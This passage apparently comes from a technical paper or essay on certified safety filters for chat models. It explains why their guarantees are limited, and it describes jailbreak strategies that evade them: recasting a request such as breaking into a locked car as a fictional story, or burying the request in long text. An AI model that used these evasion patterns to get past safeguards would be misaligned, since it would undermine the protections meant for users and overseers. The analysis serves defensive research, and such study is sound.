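All these certificates bound a single score or vote. A chat model has no single number to bound, because it can comply with a harmful request in many wordings. A developer can put a certified filter in front of a chat model, but the certificate covers only the filter's decision to block a prompt, not the model's responses to prompts that get through.

The filter also has to recognize the request in its plain form, and the attacker has to leave that form intact. "How do I get into a locked car?" followed by 20 strange tokens meets both conditions. But an attacker may seek the same information through a short story in which a retired thief teaches his niece the trade. The story doesn't contain the question, so erasing tokens can't recover it. Edit distance doesn't help either, because the story differs from the question in nearly every token, and a list of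 permitted word swaps can't describe the change.

If the attacker keeps the request word for word and buries it in a long text, a larger $d$ would in principle find it, but it would also raise more false alarms. With no limit on erasures, the filter would flag any text that contains the words of a harmful request in the right order, however far apart. That would include many long novels, which contain "how", "to", "make", "a" and "bomb" in that order.
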